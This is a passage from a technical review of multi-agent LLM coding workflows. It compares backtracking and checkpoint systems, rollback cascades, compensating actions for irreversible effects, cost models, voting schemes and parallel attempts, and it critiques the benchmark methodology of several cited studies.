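3. The agent chooses one and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try instead.
4. The system restores the files and context from that point and adds the note, along with any notes from earlier returns. It takes the results of earlier tool calls from its log, so it doesn't run those tools again.

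In Yu, Yao and colleagues' system, by contrast, the agent gives only a reason for going back and does not choose which point to return to.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks, which they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks them in a fixed order and reports only the first one that the work fails. A run ends if five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

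| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Continue from the latest state | 62.2% |
| Restart with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding only the conversation worked worse than continuing without rewinding. Restoring only the files, with the failed attempt still in the context, solved just three more tasks than continuing.

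Going back without a note also scored lower than continuing, which fits the SPROUT results on going back without a new first action. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero, which made repetition more likely, so going back without a note might do less harm in a workflow whose outputs vary more.

In a separate test, the researchers took 50 runs that had failed under the "continue" method. They gave two agents identical copies of the files and context from the end of each run and told both to try a different approach. The agent that could rewind completed 15 of the 50 tasks (30%), and the one that could only continue completed 4 (8%).

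One case, run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows why going back part of the way can beat both alternatives. The agent had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then catalogue a set of image files without changing six that were deliberately malformed. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images.

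- The agent that continued made new malformed files, but they differed from the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
- The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library. After 26 restarts it met 8 requirements.
- The agent that rewound returned to just before the catalogue step. It kept the repairs, recovered the original files and had a note about the wrong setting. It met all 10.

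The overall gain is probably larger than it would be in most workflows. Zhuang and colleagues designed the tasks so that later steps depend on earlier ones, and many involve hard-to-undo operations. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks written by other researchers, rewinding raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%, about four tasks. The agent also had a checker that reliably detected wrong work, and the same checks determined its score. With a less reliable checker, an agent could rewind and discard correct work.

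In another test, a small model reviewed every action for errors before it ran. This lowered success with GPT-5.4 to 34.1%, so blocking suspicious actions was no substitute for being able to undo them. All of these tests used a single agent, so they didn't cover cases where another agent had already used the discarded work.

### Where to save checkpoints

A system can save its state after every command, but the agent still has to choose which saved state to restore, and many of them contain unfinished work. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for agents that install the software a project needs.

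One example is DataHub, a project that combines Java, Python and a web interface. With its seventh command, the agent installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript. The installation succeeded, but that version was incompatible with a tool that the web interface needed, and the error appeared only at the fourteenth command. Undoing only the thirteenth command would have left the wrong version in place, while restarting would have discarded the working installations from the first three commands.

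HerAgent groups commands into blocks by purpose, such as installing system packages, setting up a programming language or preparing the tests. Each block ends with a quick check. If the check passes, HerAgent saves a checkpoint of the whole container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. If a block fails, HerAgent tries to repair it from the previous checkpoint, and it returns to an earlier block if the cause seems to lie there. For DataHub, it would return to just before the block that installed Node.

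Several versions were compared on 54 software projects using GPT-5.4. A project counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Unit of work | Response to a failure | Projects set up |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that follow the purpose of the work | repair the block from its checkpoint | 90.7% |
| Single commands | repair in place | 77.8% |
| Blocks that follow the purpose of the work | write the whole block again | 74.1% |
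| Single commands | undo commands | 53.7% |
| Eight fixed chunks | repair the chunk from its checkpoint | 48.1% |
| Whole script | write the whole script again | 46.3% |

Badly placed boundaries barely helped. Running the script in fixed chunks set up only one more project than running it whole, and far fewer than running single commands with repairs in place. A chunk that ends halfway through an installation has no natural check, so the system can't verify its checkpoint.

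Going back to earlier blocks explains little of the difference, since Li, Lu and colleagues report only two cases on these projects in which HerAgent did so. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking meaningful units and repairing each one from a clean state. In a code-generation workflow, similar units would end when a list of requirements is accepted or when a module passes its own tests.

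Another version of HerAgent repaired the running container but did not write the repairs back into the installation script, and it had a success rate of 25.9%. HerAgent finishes by running the complete script in a clean container, and most of these scripts failed there or in the benchmark's own test. A working state can therefore depend on changes that nobody recorded. A workflow would lose those changes when it goes back unless it had saved the whole container instead of only its scripts.

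### The domino effect

When agents exchange work, rolling one back to an earlier state can force others to roll back too. Engineers met this problem long before language models. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, first published in 1975, aimed to help systems recover from mistakes in their own design as well as hardware faults. According to *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025), the paper introduced a recovery method called the recovery block and identified the danger of using it in several communicating processes at once.

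A recovery block saves the program's state, runs one version of a routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the block restores the state and runs an alternate version. A report for NASA (1983) describes the acceptance tests, the alternates and the means of restoring the state as the main parts of a recovery block. ChipMATE's rule is similar, except that its agents write each alternate during the run.

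This works well for one isolated program. But suppose three agents are building the sales program together. Agent A writes the loading function, B writes the totals function and C writes the tests. Each decides independently when to save checkpoints.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | B tells C the name and inputs of the totals function |
| 2 | A sends B the format of the sales data |
| 3 | C saves a checkpoint |
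| 4 | C sends A some test sales |
| 5 | B saves a checkpoint |
| 6 | B sends C a finished totals function |
| 7 | A saves a checkpoint |
| 8 | A sends B a revised data format |
| 9 | A finds that the revised format is wrong |

A needs to undo only step 8, so it returns to its checkpoint from step 7. If each agent withdraws everything it sent after the checkpoint to which it returns, the following happens:

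| Agent | Returns to | Reason | Message it withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 7 | its revised format was wrong | step 8 |
| B | step 5 | it used the message from step 8 | step 6 |
| C | step 3 | it used the message from step 6 | step 4 |
| A | the start | it used the message from step 4 | step 2 |
| B | the start | it used the message from step 2 | step 1 |
| C | the start | it used the message from step 1 | none |

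One wrong message at the end has made all three agents lose all their work, which is known as the domino effect. The loss spreads this far because messages travel in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. In a one-way pipeline, rollbacks can spread only to later agents.

Most of the lost work was sound. B sent its totals function before it received the revised format, so the function could not have depended on that format. If B had saved a checkpoint just before reading the message from step 8, it could have returned there and stopped the cascade.

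### Stopping the cascade

With **coordinated checkpoints**, the agents save their states together, when no messages are in transit between them. If all three agents had done this after step 7, they would all have returned to that point and lost only the revised format. Randell's own remedy, the "conversation", also coordinates recovery. A group of processes communicates only within the group, and none may leave until all have passed their tests. The drawback is that fast agents have to wait for slow ones.

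**Recorded dependencies** let the agents work at their own pace. The workflow records what each step read, so it can later find the steps that used a withdrawn output. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this when a user changes the instructions during a run. If the change affects only the budget in a plan, it redoes the steps that read the budget and any steps that used their results. It keeps steps that read only other parts of the plan. In the three-agent example, the record would show that B wrote its totals function without reading the revised format, so C could keep using the function.

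In tests on two agent workflow systems, REVISE made 56.0% and 40.6% fewer model calls than a full restart, and 43.6% and 31.3% fewer than redoing everything after the first affected step. On the second system, however, it used only 7.9% fewer tokens than a restart, so the saving in calls overstates the saving in cost. When the record lacked the necessary detail, REVISE fell back to restarting. It relies on something else to report what has changed and does not look for errors itself.

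*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses dependencies to decide whether one subtask in a workflow can be rolled back alone. In the paper's example, one subtask reads people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another chooses a time and sends invitations. If the first subtask turns out to have read an outdated calendar, redoing only that subtask could leave people with invitations to a time that is no longer on the list. DART therefore doesn't roll back a subtask alone if completed later work has used its output, and reruns the whole task instead.

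A complete rerun doesn't withdraw the first invitations and may send a second set, although Yang, Li and colleagues describe it as always safe. DART handles only visible failures, such as timeouts and missing inputs, and people have to define the possible return points in advance.

**Isolated branches** keep unfinished work away from other agents. In *EvoGit* (2025), coding agents write new versions to separate branches of a shared history in Git, the standard version-control system. An agent can abandon its branch without affecting agents that haven't built on it. Code branches don't isolate a shared database. *GitLake* (2026) describes a system with commits, branches and merges for data, and reports hundreds of thousands of data branches in use.

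*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the agents' state. The tool works with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, and saves conversation histories, tool records and intermediate reasoning in checkpoints. A workflow can return to a checkpoint or start several branches from it without losing the results of abandoned branches.

The AgentGit experiment compared two ways of writing prompts for three steps of a four-step workflow that summarises research papers. Running all eight combinations from the beginning takes 32 steps, but sharing the early steps they have in common reduces this to 15. AgentGit finished fastest of the four frameworks tested, although it used only slightly fewer tokens than LangGraph alone. The experiment is a good demonstration of reusing earlier work, but it does not show that AgentGit helps agents recover from mistakes, because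 the test contained no errors.

### Merging branches safely

Branches delay conflicts until the branches are merged. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises a payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to consider supplier L, and merges that branch into the current one. The restored workspace doesn't show the approval or the payment, so the agent could ask for approval again, or go ahead with L although the payment to R is already on its way.

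One proposed solution is a checker that keeps a record the agent can't change. The record shows which results the task still requires, which actions the workflow has already authorised, and which calls refer to the same action. Before a restore or merge, the checker works out every permitted way to finish the task and removes those that could make a required result impossible. If none remain, it rejects the change.

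The researchers proved central parts of the method correct in Lean, a proof-checking language, but they tested it on constructed workflows. A builder would also have to write down the permitted actions and required results in advance, which is realistic for purchases or software releases but much harder for open-ended programming.

### What existing tools restore

"Rewind" can mean different things in different tools. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds before presenting its own system, Planarian. The table below combines that comparison with the details of AgentRewind.

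| Tool | Restores | Leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Framework checkpoints, such as LangChain's | conversation, intermediate results, progress through the workflow | most files, running programs, outside services |
| Sandbox checkpoints, such as Podman's or E2B's | files and running programs in an isolated environment | the agent's context, outside services |
| AgentRewind | context, files in the working folder | running programs, software installed elsewhere, outside services |
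| Planarian | files and running programs in an isolated environment, supported database changes | context, to which it adds a description of the restored state |

Restoration can be incomplete even within these categories. If the working folder is a Git repository, AgentRewind restores the files but not the repository's history, so any commits the agent made remain.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit that rewinding cannot undo effects on outside services. It also cites a report from users of the code editor Cursor that undoing one agent's changes reverted other agents' work. That report concerned version 2.0, and later versions may behave differently.

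A builder can test a rewind function by saving a checkpoint, then editing a file, installing a package, starting a program, adding a row to a test database and having a second agent edit another file. After rewinding, the builder can check which of these changes remain.

AgentRewind removes the failed attempt from the context and leaves a short note, while Planarian keeps the whole history and adds a description of the restored state. In the AgentRewind experiment, leaving the failed attempt in the context lowered success from 87.8% to 65.9%. That version lacked Planarian's description of the restored state, so the result doesn't show which approach is better. Guo and colleagues found that returning to earlier states helped an agent score higher in three computer games. On programming and database tasks, they measured only how long saving and restoring took.

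### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring a checkpoint cannot unsend an email or take back a payment. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between reversing an agent's internal state, a partly finished workflow and effects on the outside world, and finds that few systems can reverse outside effects. In a code-generation workflow, these might include publishing a package, releasing a new version of a website or changing a shared database.

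The usual remedy is a compensating action, which reverses the effect of an earlier one. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this idea from database research. It pairs each operation with one that cancels it, and records which operations depend on which, including across agents. If an agent books a hotel and then a train, and the flight booking fails, the system cancels the train before the hotel, because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

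Planarian combines compensating actions with snapshots. Suppose an agent corrects 40 rows in a shared database, then adds three rows in a second request. Planarian saves the 40 original rows before the first change and records which rows the second request adds. To undo the changes, it deletes the three added rows, restores the 40 original ones and then restores the local files and programs. It blocks requests that it cannot reverse. On 50 database tasks, this added about 3% to the completion time.

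So far, Planarian's compensating actions cover only database commands. The method also assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. If a colleague had edited one of the 40 rows after the agent did, restoring the old row would erase the colleague's edit.

Compensation is often imperfect. A refund may not include the fee, and a correction doesn't make people forget the first email. It is safer to hold back actions like payments and emails until the final check has accepted the work, as REVISE does with the effects of its tool calls.

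A restored agent may also repeat an outside action because its context no longer records it. Many services ignore a second request if it carries the same identifier as the first. But Zheng, Yang and colleagues point out that a restored agent usually writes its request from scratch, so the service may treat it as new.

The workflow should therefore keep its record of outside actions separate from the state that it restores, and ordinary code should check that record before sending anything. Even then, *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that a workflow may act twice if it acts first and crashes before recording the action. If it records the action first and crashes before acting, it may never act. Neither order prevents both problems, so the outside service has to help, for example by recognising repeated requests.

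These safeguards work only for actions the workflow can detect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and lists what each depends on, such as a complete record of the run or a correct list of irreversible actions. A script that an agent writes and runs could contact a service directly without leaving an entry in the record. A builder can prevent this by blocking network access from the agent's environment and sending every outside request through one monitored tool.

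## Counting the cost and comparing with simpler designs

A workflow that can restore any earlier state shouldn't always do so. Checks, checkpoints and repeated steps use tokens and time that a builder could instead give to more attempts by a single agent. How much backtracking saves depends mostly on the length of the task and the reliability of each step.

### What early checking saves

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a check always recognises a failed step.

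If the workflow checks every step and retries only the one that failed, each step takes 1/p executions on average, so the whole task takes n/p.

If the workflow checks every step but restarts the task at the first failure, an attempt always runs the first step, runs the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The average attempt therefore runs 1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1) = (1 − p^n)/(1 − p) steps. An attempt succeeds with probability p^n, so the workflow needs an average of 1/p^n attempts, or (1 − p^n)/((1 − p)p^n) steps in total.

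If it checks only the final result, every attempt runs all n steps, for a total of n/p^n.

| Steps | Success per step | Retry the failed step | Restart at the first failure | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 28.7 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 22.2 | 72.3 | 164.5 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 11.1 |

With ten steps and p = 0.90, stopping at the first error saves 10 step executions, and keeping the finished steps saves another 7.6. With p = 0.99, the two together save only about one.

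These figures leave out the cost of the checks. If a check costs c times as much as a step, checking and retrying each step costs (n/p)(1 + c), while checking once at the end costs (n + c)/p^n. For three steps with p = 0.90 and a reviewer that costs as much as a step (c = 1), checking every step costs as much as 6.7 steps and checking only at the end costs as much as 5.5, so it is better to review only at the end. Checking every step costs less only if c is below 0.40. That limit rises to 2.1 for ten steps at p = 0.90 and falls to 0.03 for three steps at p = 0.99. Compiling after every step is therefore nearly always worthwhile, but having a model review every step of a short, reliable chain usually is not.

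The formulas make backtracking look better than it is, for two reasons. They assume that the check finds an error immediately, but in the sales example, the wrong plan caused no test failure until five steps later. They also assume that every retry has the same chance of success, which is far too optimistic for a step the model almost never gets right. In a real workflow, counting tokens is more accurate than counting steps, because later calls often have longer contexts.

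### Comparisons that a fair test needs

A team of agents may score higher than a single call because it makes more calls, not because the agents share information. Four comparisons help separate the possible causes, and each should use the same models, tasks and tests as the team.

| Alternative to the team | Explanation of the gain that it tests |
|---|---|
| One agent with the same token budget | more computation |
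| Several independent attempts with the same selector | more chances to succeed, and a good way of choosing |
| The same team without backtracking | the roles and the division of work |
| A restart that keeps notes | lessons from failed attempts, as opposed to preserved work |

The selector, such as a set of tests, picks one submission from several attempts. If only the team can use the tests, the experiment measures the value of both the tests and the team.

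The restart needs the same care. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes sequential refinement, in which each attempt reads the previous one, with or without its test results. Without test results, the method returns the last attempt, which amounts to the accept-all rule. A team with test feedback would easily beat that version.

Many published results depend on what the team is compared with. *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with single agents (unrelated to the paper of the same name on self-modifying agents), re-examined the tables of nine studies. A team had beaten a single call in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these advantages disappeared when the team was compared with several samples from one agent. Most of the 53 had been small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion probably doesn't apply to the whole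 field.

Counting calls is not enough to match a debate's budget, because the agents also read one another's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples, where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes itself. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, but with r = 0.2 they use as many tokens as 23 samples. In *PACE*'s own experiment with a small Llama model, such a debate scored 56.7% on hard multiple-choice questions, and voting among independent samples scored 58.1%. The difference was well within chance.

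The token budgets don't have to match exactly. If independent attempts do as well with fewer tokens, the team has no advantage on those tasks. But a comparison can show that the team is better only if the alternative had at least as many tokens.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens for questions that require several facts. According to *PACE*'s count, the teams were ahead in 32 of 96 comparisons. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly.

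Splitting information among agents can lower accuracy and use more tokens when one context could have held it all. In a second *PACE* experiment, five agents each received part of the evidence for a four-way choice. After a debate they were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. One call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

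### ExecuGraph and the size of a benchmark

Small benchmarks make even a fair comparison hard to interpret. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) tested a code-writing team on 30 textbook problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in every role. A planner chooses an algorithm, a generator writes the program, a reviewer comments on it, and ordinary code runs the tests. If the program fails, the generator gets up to two more tries. An optimiser may then improve a passing program, and another agent explains the result.

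| Configuration | Problems solved | Model calls | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 73.3% | 1.0 | 389 | 17 s |
| One agent with up to two retries | 83.3% | 1.5 | 507 | 13 s |
| Full team | 76.7% | 5.1 | 3,715 | 113 s |

Removing the planner raised the team's score from 76.7% to 80.0%. Removing the reviewer left it at 76.7%.

On 30 problems, 3.3 points is one problem. The rows of the results table list five runs per problem for the full team and two for the reduced teams, but the caption gives three for each. Some per-problem scores, such as 30.4%, are also impossible with five runs, so it isn't clear how many runs the averages include. The planner may well have sometimes misled the generator, as Deekshith and colleagues suggest, but this result is little evidence for it.

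Removing the reviewer could change the score only by chance, because its comments never reached the generator and didn't affect whether the workflow accepted a program. The experiment therefore can't show whether a reviewer with some influence would help.

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the team's advantage over a single call runs from −10.0 to +17.3 points, and for its advantage over one agent with retries from −19.3 to +6.0. The difference in token use is much clearer, with the team using seven times as many tokens as the agent with retries. Deekshith and colleagues recommend the retrying agent for models of this size. The team and the retrying agent both received feedback from the same tests that determined their scores.

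With a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the team of agents raised the score on graph problems from 57.5% to 80.0%, which Deekshith and colleagues call their strongest positive signal. But the team scored lower on the other two types of problem, and its overall score was 76.7%, compared with 77.2% for a single call.

A builder can estimate in advance how many problems a comparison needs. If two designs get different results on 20% of problems, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about ±16 points with 30 problems. Narrowing it to ±3 points takes roughly 850 problems. Running each problem several times averages out the model's randomness but doesn't make up for a small or unusual selection of problems, so five runs of 30 problems are much less informative than one run of 150.

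### Voting on every small step

A workflow can instead ask for the same step several times and take a vote, which needs no tests or rollback. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Every move is a separate task for the model. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The workflow keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the worst case all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If each vote is independently right with probability p, the right answer then wins with probability

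p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and the vote takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. With p = 0.998 and k = 2, about four moves in a million go wrong, so the chance of completing the puzzle is only 1.5%. With k = 3 it is 99%. The lead that a workflow needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini with k = 3 and made every move correctly. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, because these were signs of confused reasoning.

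Voting takes more computation than retrying with a good check. For the ten-step task with p = 0.90, voting with k = 3 takes about 37 calls and succeeds 98.6% of the time. With a perfect check, retrying takes 11 step executions and always succeeds eventually.

Voting also fails when errors are not independent. If the model's most common answer to a step is wrong, more votes make the workflow more likely to choose it. In two test runs on 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that failed both times. But in the full run, some steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the parser was lenient and long answers were allowed, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

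*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to business tasks such as checking invoices. The system divides a task into small actions and runs each one five times, using models from several companies. It groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it collects more answers, up to 13. A model then picks the best answer from the winning group.

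Patel and colleagues report that this lowers the error rate from 5% per action to 3.4 per million. But the appendix derives such rates from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors, and gives no count of observed mistakes. For 13 answers, the formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4. The stated rule also accepts a wrong answer that wins by three votes to two, without collecting more votes. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between errors from different model families. At that correlation, their own bound guarantees only an error rate below about 0.4%, over a thousand times the reported figure.

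Both systems need answers that a program can compare. A position in Towers of Hanoi has one correct next move under the given strategy, but a programming task has many correct solutions, and two of them may have almost no lines in common. Grouping programs by similar text is also risky, because a correct program and a wrong one can differ only in whether they use `<` or `<=`. A workflow can instead run the programs and vote on their outputs, but the experiments on independently written versions showed that programs often share mistakes.

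Not every coding task can be cut into steps that small, either. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in the prompt and left voting on plans to later work. If each call has to make m decisions instead of one, the cost of voting grows exponentially with m, because exact matches between answers become rare. In the sales example, voting on the totals function wouldn't have helped, since every voter would have followed the same wrong plan.

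Voting can work well for narrow questions within a coding task. For example, voters could decide what result a test should expect for "banana", as long as they see the task and not the plan.

### Backtracking or parallel attempts

When a reliable selector exists, the main alternative to backtracking is to run several attempts in parallel and keep the best. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and on Sudoku with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

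Qin and colleagues trained two kinds of small model from scratch. One learned from records of a search program, including its dead ends, and backtracked in the same way. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts at each problem, succeeding if any was right. With equal computation, the backtracking model did worse on CountDown and better on Sudoku.

The researchers attribute the contrast partly to search depth. CountDown takes three operations, whereas a hard Sudoku leaves 50 to 60 cells to fill. They tested this by joining two CountDown puzzles into one, which narrowed the gap and sometimes reversed it. Starting with ten more Sudoku cells filled in reduced the advantage of backtracking for the larger model, but the results for the smaller one were unclear. The cost formulas are consistent with this explanation, since keeping finished steps saves more on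 long chains.

The training material mattered too. The search program solved only 57% of the CountDown puzzles, which limited how well a model could do by imitating it. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the backtracking model solved nearly 70%.

These were tiny models solving puzzles whose answers are trivial to verify. They also backtracked within a single text, so every dead end stayed in the context and increased the compute needed for later tokens. A workflow that restores an earlier context avoids some of that extra compute.

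Results on code are less favourable to sequential work. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that parallel attempts were consistently better than sequential ones on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models. With Gemini, the sequential method that kept its whole history gained nothing from extra attempts, while a version that kept less of it did improve.

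*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once parallel attempts have solved the easy problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computation. On long software tasks, SPROUT's backtracking beat independent attempts with fewer tokens. The tasks probably explain much of this difference, since a LiveCodeBench answer is one short program with little finished work to keep, while a long software task has a lot.

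A workflow can also combine teamwork with parallel attempts. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours each on automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up GPU code. Ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

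If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. That multiple is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best score is therefore 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for 100 single agents and 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for ten teams. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from selecting the best result.

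After a few dozen runs of each design, a builder can use the same calculation to decide whether the more expensive one is worth the extra cost. The calculation predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks and did worst where scores were far from normally distributed. The comparison between teams and agents is somewhat noisy because each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so "the best of ten teams" is close to the best team run the researchers saw.

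The successful teams had no planner and no fixed roles. On the three tasks where Wang and colleagues report the comparison, replacing the forum with a manager that assigned the work made teams perform worse than independent agents.

### Choosing a design

A builder can start with the cheapest design and move on only if its measured results aren't good enough.

1. Run one agent on a few hundred tasks with hidden tests, and let it retry when separate trusted tests fail. Keep this design if it meets the target. If it already solves about half the tasks, a team may well lower the score, as Kim and colleagues found.

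2. Rerun the failed tasks about ten times each. If many of them succeed at least once and a reliable selector exists, use independent attempts. They are easy to run in parallel and need no rollback.

3. If no trusted tests exist but the steps are small, known in advance and have one comparable right answer, vote on each step. Label a sample of steps first and look for any where the most common answer is wrong, because voting will make those worse.

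4. If tasks are long, independent attempts rarely finish them and a check works on partial results, try backtracking. Start with one agent, since restoring its state is simpler. Add others if they bring information that one context can't hold, or if their mistakes differ from those of the first.

For a team with backtracking, the check's f/s ratio must also be below the threshold set by d, r and the current accuracy. *PACE* derives the same condition for debates with an outside verifier. The builder should then run the four comparisons at the same token budget and measure how many turns are worth the tokens they use, since extra turns and candidates didn't always help ChipMATE.

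Some tasks fit none of these designs because no check is reliable and the answers can't be compared. More agents are unlikely to help with such tasks, and the money is better spent on writing trusted tests or human review.
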